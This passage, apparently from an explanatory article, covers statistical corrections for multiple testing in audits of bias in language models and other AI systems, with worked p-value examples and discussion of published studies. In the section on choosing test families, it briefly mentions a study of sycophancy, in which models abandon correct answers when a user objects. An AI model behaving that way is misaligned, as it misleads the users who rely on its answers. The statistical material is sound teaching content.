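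The 24 results also overlap, since several accuracy measures come from the same systems. But the correlations are too strong, and too consistent across both types of embedding, for repeated testing to plausibly explain them. The identical p-values are probably the lowest that the team's permutation test could return. With half as many shuffles, the minimum would have been about 0.0004, and none of the 192 results would have remained significant after the correction.

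### Does bias grow with model size?

Marcuzzi and colleagues correlated the size of a model's bias with its number of parameters. They calculated 30 correlations across the same 12 models, one for each combination of five benchmarks, three types of bias (gender, race and religion) and two kinds of question. A model either chose between two options, such as two job candidates (comparative questions), or judged one at a time (isolated questions).

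Ten of the 30 correlations have p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance, and nine of the ten come from comparative questions. All 15 correlations for comparative questions are positive, while those for isolated questions are a mix of positive and negative. This pattern fits the team's conclusion that larger models show more bias when they have to compare groups.

The evidence is weaker than ten significant results suggest. With 12 models, a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.576 to about 0.80. Only two correlations pass, 0.819 for gender and 0.841 for race, both from the DiscrimEvalGen benchmark. A third, at 0.798, just misses. The paper describes the correlation as always significant on three of the benchmarks, but one of those nine results, 0.491 for religion, is below even the uncorrected threshold.

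The two strongest results also depend on how the researchers define model size. Some models use only part of their parameters for each word they process. The main analysis leaves these models out, which is reasonable but not the only option. When the researchers included all 19 models and counted every parameter, the two correlations fell to 0.340 and 0.369. When they counted only the parameters in use, the correlations were 0.838 and 0.844. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would misjudge how secure the finding is.

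The 30 correlations are far from independent because they all use the same models and the same list of sizes. If the few largest models are unusually biased for a reason other than size, such as a shared training method, many correlations will rise together. A permutation test could account for most of this overlap. The researchers would shuffle the 12 sizes among the models, keep each model's bias scores together, and count how many of the 30 correlations were significant after each shuffle. If shuffled sizes often produced ten or more significant correlations, the observed ten would be weak evidence that bias grows with size.

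## Which correction suits a bias study?

A correction for multiple tests reduces false positives across a family of tests by requiring stronger evidence to call each result significant. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This share counts as zero when no result is significant.

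Holm's method is a good default for a study that will name particular group pairs as biased, because it limits the chance of any false positive however the tests are related. Benjamini-Hochberg detects more differences and suits a first screen whose results someone will retest on new data. Permutation methods can detect more than Holm's method when the tests overlap heavily. With only five checkpoints, however, a study has little power to detect differences under any correction.

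### Four procedures and ten p-values

Suppose the example study tests its ten group pairs on one measure at one epoch and gets these p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.046, 0.18, 0.41 and 0.73. Without a correction, seven are significant at the 5 percent level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005. Two p-values pass. The correction works under any dependence between the tests, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, and ten chances of 0.005 add up to 0.05. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), an online statistics notebook, describes the correction as assuming that false positives never coincide. The sum is exact only in that case, but the correction is still valid in others, where it is stricter than it needs to be. The notebook correctly states that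 independence barely helps, since the exact cut-off for ten independent tests is 0.0051. A much more lenient cut-off is possible only if false positives tend to occur together.

Holm's method, from 1979, relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m-1), the next with α/(m-2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All the earlier ones are significant.

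Three p-values pass. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α. Suppose six of the ten null hypotheses are true. Before its first false positive, the method can have rejected at most the four false ones, so its threshold at that point is at most α/6. The chance that any of the six true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most 6 × α/6 = α, however the tests depend on one another. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni does, so the main reason to keep Bonferroni is that it extends easily to confidence intervals. For ten pairs, a study can report 99.5 percent intervals.

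The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

Five p-values pass. The 2001 Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure follows the same steps but first divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, and only one p-value passes.

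| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | – | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.034 | 0.005 | – | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 0.046 | 0.005 | – | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
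| Significant results | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The three largest p-values fail under every method.

The five Benjamini-Hochberg results carry a weaker guarantee than the three from Holm's method. The guarantee limits the average share of false positives over many studies to 5 percent, so the share in a single list can be higher. It also covers only the list as a whole, not a subset that a reader picks out, such as the two pairs that involve one particular group. If no group differs from any other, every significant result is a false positive, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

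### Dependence between group pairs

*Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have positive regression dependence on the true null hypotheses. Roughly, the second condition means that a higher p-value for one true null hypothesis never makes high p-values for other hypotheses less likely.

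Group pairs do not have this property. An unusually high score for group B by luck raises the gap B - C and lowers the gap A - B. In 1999, Williams, Jones and Tukey ran simulations of all-pairs comparisons and conjectured that the procedure controls the false discovery rate anyway. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, proved this for the case in which the number of groups and the number of observations per group both grow without limit. Their proof also requires groups of roughly similar size and at least one large gap. They count errors of direction, such as declaring A above B when B is really above A, as false discoveries too.

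The cited examples have 10 to 72 groups. For five groups with a few dozen prompts each, simulations, though not the theorem, provide decent support for Benjamini-Hochberg. Serious failures seem unlikely when comparing pairs of groups.

Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but it is usually a poor choice for a small family of tests. Its lowest threshold for ten tests is 0.0017, about a third of Bonferroni's, even though its guarantee is weaker. It becomes more lenient than Bonferroni only from the third-smallest p-value onwards. A researcher who doubts that the Benjamini-Hochberg conditions hold for ten pairs will generally do better with Holm's method. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) develops a procedure that always makes at least as many rejections as Benjamini-Yekutieli, but it requires full or partial knowledge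 of how the tests depend on each other.

### Using the overlap between tests

Bonferroni and Holm's method allow for the worst possible dependence. A permutation method can measure the actual dependence instead. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed the best-known version, which compares every result with the largest one that chance would produce. If all five groups answer the same prompts, it works like this:

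1. Compute a standardised gap for each of the ten pairs.
2. Shuffle the five group labels within each prompt, recompute all ten gaps and record the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The corrected p-value for a pair is the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose largest gap is at least as big as that pair's gap.

Each shuffle recomputes all the gaps from the same answers, so the method accounts for the overlap between pairs. Its advantage over Bonferroni is greatest when tests nearly duplicate each other. If a study adds a second bias measure that almost always agrees with the first, Bonferroni halves its cut-off, but the largest gap in each shuffle hardly changes.

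Shuffling all five labels assumes that no group differs from any other. If the model treats group A differently, the shuffles mix A's answers into the other groups, which can make the test of B against C too strict or too lenient. The method is still reliable for showing that some gap exists, but less reliable for identifying which other pairs differ.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) used a version of the largest-statistic rule that avoids a similar problem. They had language models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on questionnaire items, then tested 738 combinations of two identities to see whether a model treated any of them differently from what the separate identities predict. For each model, they fitted the separate effect of every identity, kept those effects, and randomly flipped the signs of what was left over. They did this 2,000 times, each time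 recording the largest standardised departure among the 738 combinations. An observed departure was significant if it exceeded 95 percent of these maximums.

To check the method, the team built artificial data from real answers but without any interactions between identities. Across 22 settings, between 2.6 and 7.0 percent of the datasets had at least one false positive, close to the intended 5 percent. Rounding the artificial answers to a four- or five-point scale, as in the real questionnaires, creates small interactions of its own, and 40 percent of the rounded datasets had at least one significant combination. The figure is 20 percent if detections of the largest rounding effects do not count as errors. In the real answers of 13 open models, the method found an average of 22 significant combinations per model, some of which may also come from rounding.

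Tukey's test is the classical method for comparing all pairs of groups. It compares each gap between two group means with the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest means that would be expected if the true means were all equal. With five groups and large samples, a pair is significant if its uncorrected p-value is below about 0.0064, while Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005. The standard version assumes independent groups of equal size with roughly normal scores and equal variances, and the Tukey-Kramer version allows groups of different sizes. Neither version suits an audit in which every group answers the same prompts, because the groups' scores are then correlated.

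Juliet Shaffer's 1986 version of Holm's method loosens some thresholds by using the logical relations among the hypotheses. If groups A and B differ, each of the other three groups must differ from at least one of them, so at least four of the ten null hypotheses are false and at most six are true. After the first rejection, the next threshold is therefore 0.05/6 instead of 0.05/9. For the ten p-values above, this version still gives three significant results.

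### Running an overall test before the pairs

Many researchers first run one overall test, such as analysis of variance, to check whether any group differs. They compare pairs of groups only if that test is significant, and they do not correct those comparisons. This limits the family-wise error rate to 5 percent when all the groups are equal, because the overall test then gives a false positive only 5 percent of the time.

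With three groups, the protection is complete. If one group differs from the other two, only one true null hypothesis remains, and testing it at the 5 percent level needs no correction.

With five groups, Fisher's least significant difference procedure does not keep the chance of any false positive at 5 percent. Suppose a model treats group A very differently and the other four exactly alike. The overall test will almost certainly be significant because of A. The six uncorrected tests among B, C, D and E then have about a 20 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Anthony Hayter's 1986 modification fixes this by using Tukey's threshold for four groups after a significant overall test on five. In large samples, a pair then needs an uncorrected p-value below about 0.010 to count as significantly different.

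The general solution is closed testing, in which a researcher declares B and C different only after rejecting every combination of equalities that includes B = C, such as B = C = D, or B = C together with D = E. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, presents closed testing as a basis for designing and understanding methods that control the family-wise error rate. Holm's method is a special case of closed testing.

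Tukey's test and Holm's method each control the family-wise error rate on their own, so neither needs a significant overall test first, and requiring one can only remove findings.

### When too few p-values are possible

Corrections lower the p-value needed for significance, and a sample may be too small for an exact test to reach it. The smallest p-value an exact Spearman test can give on five checkpoints is 0.0167. This equals Bonferroni's cut-off for three tests, so a perfectly ordered trend just passes. With four tests the cut-off is 0.0125, and no trend can pass. Holm's method fails at the same point because it starts from the same threshold.

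| Exact test | Smallest p-value | Largest family in which Bonferroni or Holm can reject anything |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, 5 checkpoints | 0.0167 | 3 tests |
| Spearman, 6 checkpoints | 0.0028 | 18 tests |
| One-sided WEAT, 4 words per target list | 0.014 | 3 tests |
| One-sided WEAT, 5 words per target list | 0.0040 | 12 tests |
| Sign-flipping, 6 training runs | 0.031 | 1 test |
| Sign-flipping, 10 training runs | 0.0020 | 25 tests |

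Benjamini-Hochberg can get past this limit, but only if many results are extreme. With ten pairs and five checkpoints, a perfectly ordered trend has a p-value of 0.0167. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold doesn't reach that value until the fourth-smallest p-value, so the procedure rejects nothing unless at least four pairs have perfectly ordered trends. With all 20 trend tests in the example study, at least seven trends must be perfectly ordered. Benjamini-Yekutieli requires all ten trends to be perfectly ordered when there are ten tests, and with 20 tests it can never reject anything.

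With a permutation method, the corrected p-value depends on how many different patterns the ten pairs' scores follow across the five epochs. Suppose a researcher shuffles the epochs, keeping the ten pairs' scores from each epoch together, and there are no ties. Each pair's scores are then perfectly ordered in exactly two of the 120 arrangements. If all ten pairs follow different patterns, counting mirror images as the same pattern, 20 arrangements produce a perfect trend in at least one pair, and the corrected p-value for a perfect trend is 20/120, or 0.17. If all ten follow the same pattern, it is 2/120, or 0.02. It can be 0.05 or lower only if the pairs follow at most three different patterns. So the method may work when the gaps rise and fall together, but it still assumes that checkpoints are interchangeable, which is doubtful.

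Software that uses the t formula hides the problem, because it gives a perfectly ordered trend a p-value of 0, which remains significant after any correction for any number of tests.

The number of random shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level cannot reject any hypothesis when there are more than 50 tests. Running more shuffles solves this, as long as enough different arrangements exist.

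The Bonferroni correction counts every test, including those that can never be significant. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) describes this problem in a study of word order across language families. A family with only one language has a p-value of at least 0.5, so testing it adds to the penalty with no chance of a significant result. Excluding small families would require an arbitrary size threshold, so the paper instead uses a permutation method called minP, which compares each p-value with the smallest one that shuffled data produce. Tests that can't produce small p-values then add little or nothing to the penalty. The same method would suit audits in which many comparisons involve only a few changed answers, such as the 720 persona tests by Sorokovikova and colleagues.

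Even when significance is possible, a correction can make it unlikely. Without correction, the hiring audit had 62 percent power with 20 differing answers. At Bonferroni's cut-off for ten tests, the answers must split at least 17 to 3, and power drops to 23 percent. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human annotators, handles this sensibly. It applies Holm's method to six pairwise tests and calculates each test's power under that correction. When a test's power is below 80 percent, the paper reports the estimate and its interval without drawing a conclusion from the test.

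### Corrections cannot repair invalid p-values

Every correction assumes that the individual p-values are valid. Hemerik defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, its probability of falling at or below any cut-off c is at most c. This has to hold at very small cut-offs, because corrections use those.

Suppose a study tests only three group pairs over five epochs and applies Bonferroni. If the bias scores drift like random walks, each pair has a 12.5 percent chance of a perfectly ordered trend, which passes the corrected cut-off. With three independent pairs, the chance of at least one false positive is 33 percent, although the correction is supposed to keep it at 5 percent.

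Rahul and colleagues had far more data. They ran a separate regression for each questionnaire item and applied Bonferroni across all items and combinations of identities, roughly 50,000 to 60,000 tests. On artificial data without interactions, ordinary standard errors gave at least one false positive in every dataset. With the same correction, standard errors that allow the amount of noise to differ between combinations reduced this to 3.3 percent of datasets.

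Using the wrong null hypothesis can also produce false positives. A common measure of intersectional bias checks whether a combination of identities lies further from the average than either identity does alone. When the team tested this measure by shuffling identities across personas, it falsely flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations. Shuffling removes the effects of single identities as well as their interactions, so two separate biases that only added together looked like an interaction. With a null hypothesis that kept the separate effects, the same measure gave 0.03 false flags per dataset.

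### Which tests belong in the family?

The example study could treat its 100 single-epoch tests as one family, or as ten families of ten pairs. No formula determines the choice, but a sensible starting point is to group the tests from which the researchers will pick their findings. If they plan to report only final-epoch gaps on WEAT, the family has ten tests. If they plan to highlight any significant result, at any epoch on either measure, the family has all 100.

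Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show how much this decision can matter. They study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer when a user objects. One of their two main findings is that moving a formatting instruction changes the measured sycophancy of two models in opposite directions, with p = 0.0059. They applied Holm's method to three possible families:

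| Family | Rank of this p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 main tests | 4th | 0.0167 | yes |
| 13 tests from the instruction experiment | 2nd | 0.0042 | no |
| All 41 tests | 18th | 0.0021 | no |

The threshold depends on how many hypotheses the method has not yet rejected, and this result passes if no more than eight remain, including its own. The team adopted the six-test family, arguing that a study should not face a stricter threshold for adding replications and checks. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had fixed the family before seeing the results. They publish all three versions, so readers can decide which to accept. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the result would have stayed significant even in the family of 41, because so many of the other p-values were very small.

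This sensitivity to the other p-values makes Benjamini-Hochberg easier to manipulate, even by accident. Suppose the researchers add ten tests to the original ten pairs. These could be checks that are bound to succeed, such as whether a model associates pleasant words more with flowers than with insects, or tests of effects that do not exist. The table shows how many of the original ten p-values are significant in each case.

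| Family | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ten pairs and ten tests with p near 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ten pairs and ten tests with p near 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Including obvious effects in a Benjamini-Hochberg family makes it easier for doubtful ones to reach significance, so the obvious effects should be left out. Including them in Holm's method doesn't change the results for the remaining ten, because it rejects the null hypotheses for the obvious effects first and then tests the ten against the same thresholds as if they were the whole family.

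*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extends WEAT to models that turn whole sentences into vectors. It applies Holm's method at the 1 percent level to all models and tests as a single family, including those that appear only in the supplement, so the choice of which results to print can't affect the correction. The main results include 12 significant associations for the "double bind", a stereotype under which women in male-dominated jobs seem either incompetent or unlikable, but only two remained significant after the correction.

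With such a wide family of hypotheses, short word lists can also make significance impossible. In the test of male and female names with career and family words, three models had effect sizes of about 1.8, close to the maximum, but none of the three results survived the correction, probably because their p-values couldn't get low enough. With eight names per list, the p-value can't fall below 1/12,870. That is too high for Holm's method at the 1 percent level if more than 128 hypotheses remain, and the ten original WEAT tests, in word and sentence form for seven models, already make 140.

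All three models passed the sentence version of the test, which puts each name into eight templates such as "This is Adam." The extra sentences allow much smaller p-values, but the eight sentences about Adam are not independent observations. The correction therefore favoured the tests with less trustworthy p-values.

*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models explain a person's success or failure by effort and ability or by luck and the difficulty of the task. It treated the tests for each model and type of identity as a separate family, with Benjamini-Hochberg as the main correction and Holm's method as a stricter check. For one model's 600 nationality tests, 478 results were significant without a correction, 472 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 372 with Holm's method. Benjamini-Hochberg removed only six because its threshold rises with the number of findings,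 reaching 0.039 at the 472nd result. The threshold for Holm's method was about 0.0002 when it stopped.

However, these counts don't show bias between groups, because each test only checks whether one group's score differs from zero. A nonzero score means that the model leans towards one type of explanation for that group. A model that credited everyone's success to effort would produce significant results for every nationality while treating them all alike. Showing bias requires testing the differences between groups, and those tests would form another family.

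Separate families also allow more errors in total. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, tests ways to reduce the bias and applies Holm's method separately to 72 tests about violent content and 96 about unequal decisions. This fits a paper that makes a separate claim about each outcome, but the chance of at least one false positive across the two families can be as high as 10 percent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the individual words in each comparison, but does not correct across its nine domains or across models and measures. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive. It recommends that future studies use hierarchical control of the false discovery rate, which tests broad hypotheses first and then tests detailed ones only where the broad ones are significant.

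Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by changing what they compare. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with a single target, such as the population average, and uses Benjamini-Hochberg to flag the groups that differ from it. Five groups then require five tests, instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. Researchers can also set a tolerance so that only gaps above a chosen size count.

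Tang and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate stays below the chosen level for large samples, a target known in advance and groups that do not overlap. An audit that compares men, women, Black people and white people breaks the last condition, because each person belongs to two groups. Splitting the data into Black men, Black women, white men and white women removes the overlap but leaves fewer observations in each group. If the target is an average calculated from the same data, the tests are no longer independent either. They state that the result remains robust in that case, but a very large group can still pull the average towards its own score and make the other groups look unusual.

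## Should an audit for bias correct for multiple tests at all?

Some researchers leave their tests uncorrected on purpose, because a correction can hide real biases. In the hiring audit, a Bonferroni correction for ten tests cut the power from 62 to 23 percent.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends mainly on how auditors choose the results they report. Auditors who search many comparisons and report the groups that stand out should correct. If they test a single comparison chosen in advance, they have nothing to correct for. In an early screen, they can accept more false alarms, as long as someone retests whatever they find.

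### The case for correcting

If a model treats five groups identically, an uncorrected audit of all ten pairs has a 29 percent chance of finding a significant gap. Publishing that gap accuses the developer of a bias that does not exist. The developer may also spend months working on the wrong group before addressing one with a real problem.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, highlights the widest gap in error rates between any two groups. Because the audit selects that pair for the size of its gap, it tests every pair and applies Holm's correction.

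The history of genetics shows what happens without such discipline. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes how researchers from the 1980s to the early 2000s tested individual genes for links to complex diseases, and few of the findings replicated. Teams that got a significant result by chance were the most likely to publish. Later studies tested about a million genetic variants at once, and the field adopted a significance cut-off of 0.00000005, which is a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Geneticists accept missing real effects with this cut-off because they had already wasted so much work on false leads.

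### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known argument against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Corrections reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Rothman also objected to the assumption behind them that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data, which he called the universal null hypothesis. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

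This argument is somewhat persuasive for language models. They learn from text full of stereotypes, so it is hard to believe that any model treats every pair of groups exactly alike. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (Perneger, 1998) adds that a correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran.

In *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, Frane (2020) replies that corrections do not assume every difference is due to chance. With only two true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive without correction is almost twice the intended 5 percent. Even if every group differs, a sample can exaggerate a gap or reverse its direction. If a correction causes a real effect to be missed, the non-significant result still leaves the question open, and researchers can investigate further. Frane says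 the proper way to miss fewer effects is to collect a larger sample.

For language models that is usually good advice, because more prompts cost little. The hiring audit would need nearly 40 differing answers instead of 20 to get back to 62 percent power at Bonferroni's cut-off for ten tests. But an audit of medical images cannot easily find more patients from a small group, so the researchers have to choose which error to risk.

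### Weighing false alarms against missed biases

Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are rare and false positives do far more harm than missed effects. They also argue against making no correction at all, because in a broad search nobody can judge by intuition how many findings are due to chance.

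A small calculation shows how much both conditions matter. Suppose a researcher repeats the hiring audit for ten occupations and gets 20 differing answers in each. The model is fair in eight occupations and favours James in the other two, as strongly as in the earlier power example.

| Average number per study | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 8 fair occupations | 0.33 | 0.02 |
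| Missed biases among 2 unfair occupations | 0.77 | 1.55 |

The correction prevents about 0.31 false alarms but makes the audit miss about 0.78 more biases. It is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least two and a half times as harmful as a missed bias. If the model were unfair in only one occupation in 100, the same cut-offs would prevent almost ten false alarms for every extra bias missed. Correcting would be the better choice unless a missed bias were about ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

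A false alarm harms the developer, while a missed bias harms job applicants, who usually have no say in the cut-off. Greenland and Hofman advise readers to ask who gains or loses from each recommendation. They doubt that anyone can do more to resolve the dispute than show how the results change under different assumptions.

Pawitan and Sjölander also point out that scientists can accept provisional findings, but the public wants a clear answer and does not like to be misled. A loose cut-off is therefore easier to defend in a developer's internal testing than in a press release.

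### A brain-scan study without correction

In *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation*, Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues (2022) tested a model that labels brain regions in scans. They trained versions of it on different mixes of white men and women, then measured accuracy separately for 78 regions. They did not correct for multiple tests, to stay sensitive to possible bias, but they used a significance cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

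In 53 regions, the version trained only on men was significantly less accurate on women than the version trained only on women. In 36 regions, the version trained only on women was significantly less accurate on men than the version trained only on men. No region showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. At this cut-off, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant region per comparison on average.

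The team trained each version only twice, so one version could have been better by luck, but a lucky version would probably have done better on both sexes. Instead, each version did better on the sex it was trained on. The main finding is convincing without a correction, and it would also have remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The threshold is 0.034 for the 53rd of 78 results and 0.023 for the 36th, and all the p-values are at or below 0.01.

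A secondary finding is much weaker. With equal numbers of men and women in the training data, the model was significantly less accurate for women in three regions, and Ioannou and colleagues conclude that some sex bias remains with balanced data. If the 78 tests were independent, three or more regions would be significant by chance about 4 percent of the time. Accuracy in different regions of the same scan is probably correlated, which would raise that probability. With only three significant results, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is about 0.002.

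Correcting for multiple tests would have left the team's strongly supported findings intact and given readers reason to be cautious about the three regions. Researchers who want to preserve sensitivity can report both corrected and uncorrected results.

### "At least one pair differs" or "this pair differs"

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that whether a test needs correction depends on the claim. In his example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. The claim that attitudes differ for at least one subject could be wrong because of a false positive on any of the three tests, so each test needs a cut-off of about 0.017. The claim that attitudes differ for biology depends on one test, whose false positive rate is 5 percent even if the study includes millions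 of other tests, so Rubin concludes that it needs no correction.

Rubin thinks many researchers correct for a claim they never make. He cites a review of 109 papers that used corrections, in all of which the researchers interpreted their tests one at a time. One of his examples is an experiment on study methods with p-values of 0.003 and 0.048. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for two tests and treated the second result as non-significant. By his reasoning, they could have claimed both effects at the 5 percent level.

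An audit of ten group pairs would therefore need a correction to claim that the model treats at least one pair differently, but not to claim that it favours group A over group B.

Rubin's arithmetic is correct, but it describes a test whose result the researcher would report either way. An auditor who tests ten pairs and announces only the significant ones has used the results to choose which claims to make. In the earlier example of an agency that audits 1,000 models, every test had a false positive rate below 5 percent, yet more than a third of the significant results were false. Readers who see only the announced results need to know what share of them are false.

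Rubin also holds that a corrected test supports only the joint claim and so cannot identify which pair differs. Frane rightly rejects this view, because the guarantees of the Bonferroni and Holm methods also hold when only some of the null hypotheses are true.

*To adjust or not to adjust?*, an article on statistics in sport science, recommends no routine correction for a few comparisons fixed in advance, but does recommend one when researchers select the findings they report from many comparisons. Most bias audits are of the second kind. Frane sees no scientific basis for exempting planned tests, because planning tests does not reduce the number of false positives they produce. The disagreement matters little when an audit plans two comparisons and reports both, but Frane has the better argument when an audit plans ten.

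### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

An exploratory test looks for patterns worth investigating. A confirmatory test checks a hypothesis that the researchers chose before seeing the data.

The same p-value can mean different things depending on whether the researchers chose their main measure beforehand. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function in daily life, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had declared this measure their main interest beforehand, they could have left the 0.007 uncorrected. Outsiders cannot tell whether a measure was chosen beforehand unless the researchers recorded their plan.

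*KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, is designed to separate the measures it tests from those it only reports. It tests one measure chosen in advance, the largest gap in error rates between groups, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the planned comparisons. The measures it only reports include how well predicted risks match actual outcomes.

Zhou (2026) makes a similar division after the main tests in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*. Zhou asked six models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, what proportion of people hold the view in each of 73 stereotyped statements, then replaced the target group in each statement with a comparison group. All six models rated the stereotypes higher when they were about the target groups, by 0.84 to 2.08 points on average.

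The study's three main measures cover the change of group, informal style and sarcasm. Its main conclusions held after a Bonferroni correction. Separate results for gender, region and occupation are uncorrected. Zhou labels them exploratory and uses them only to suggest hypotheses.

The caution is justified because all six models rated the same 25 occupational statements. The gap was largest for occupation in every model, but those statements may have been stronger stereotypes than the others, so the agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Correcting for multiple tests would not solve this problem. Someone would have to write new statements and test the models again.

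Labeling a result exploratory also works only if people treat it as unconfirmed. Zhou notes that reducing one bias can affect other groups, so a developer who acts on an unconfirmed pattern could do harm.

### Why a non-significant gap does not show fairness

Even without a correction, a non-significant result from a small audit is not evidence of fairness, as *KAISEN* warns. To show that a model is acceptably fair, an audit needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every gap larger than a stated tolerance.

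Suppose an audit finds a gap of 2 percentage points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from -3 to 7, and the auditors have decided in advance to tolerate gaps of up to 5 points in either direction. The usual test against zero gives p = 0.51. The equivalence test works like this:

1. The interval extends 5 points either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 5/1.645 = 3.04.
2. To test whether the true gap could be -5 or lower, compute (2 + 5)/3.04 = 2.30. The one-sided p-value is 0.01.
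3. To test whether it could be 5 or higher, compute (5 - 2)/3.04 = 0.99. The one-sided p-value is 0.16.
4. Both p-values must be below 0.05 to show that the gap is within the tolerance.

The second p-value is too high, so the audit has shown neither bias nor fairness. The 90 percent interval leads to the same conclusion, because it would have to lie entirely between -5 and 5 to show fairness, and it does not. The interval is set at 90 percent because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 percent chance of error.

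| Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion with a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | -3 to 7 | the gap could be zero or too large |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | a real gap, but within the tolerance |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | a real gap that may be too large |
| 8 | 6 to 10 | the gap is too large |

If the estimate stayed at 2 points, the audit would need almost three times as many observations to pass. It would need more than six times as many to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is 2 points. Auditors could also make the original result pass by raising the tolerance to 8 points, so they must set the tolerance before they see the data.

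An audit that uses equivalence tests to claim that all ten group pairs are within the tolerance does not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because it must pass all ten tests. If even one pair is outside the tolerance, that pair has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, so the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of making the claim falsely. But requiring every test to pass reduces power. If each test had an 80 percent chance of passing and the tests were independent, all ten would pass only 11 percent of the time.

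### Certifying a violation or screening for one

Tang, Xie and Zhu (*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, 2026) consider a gap unacceptably large when it exceeds a tolerance. Their null hypothesis is that the gap lies between zero and the tolerance, in a direction of harm chosen beforehand. They provide one test for certifying a violation and two for screening.

The certifying test suits a regulator who needs strong evidence before accusing anyone. In large samples, it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly certifying a group exactly at the tolerance, and almost no chance of wrongly certifying one well within it. The screening tests are for early warnings, where missing a violation may be worse than raising an extra alert.

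To compare the tests, the team simulated audits of 26 separate groups with 1,000 observations in total, or about 38 per group. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5 percent level and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives results for normally distributed scores.

| True gaps | What the row measures | Certifying test | Basic screening | Stronger screening | t-test |
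|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | audits with a false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| All exactly at the tolerance | audits with a false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% | 3% |
| All 0.25 above the tolerance | violations found | 29% | 32% | 59% | 25% |

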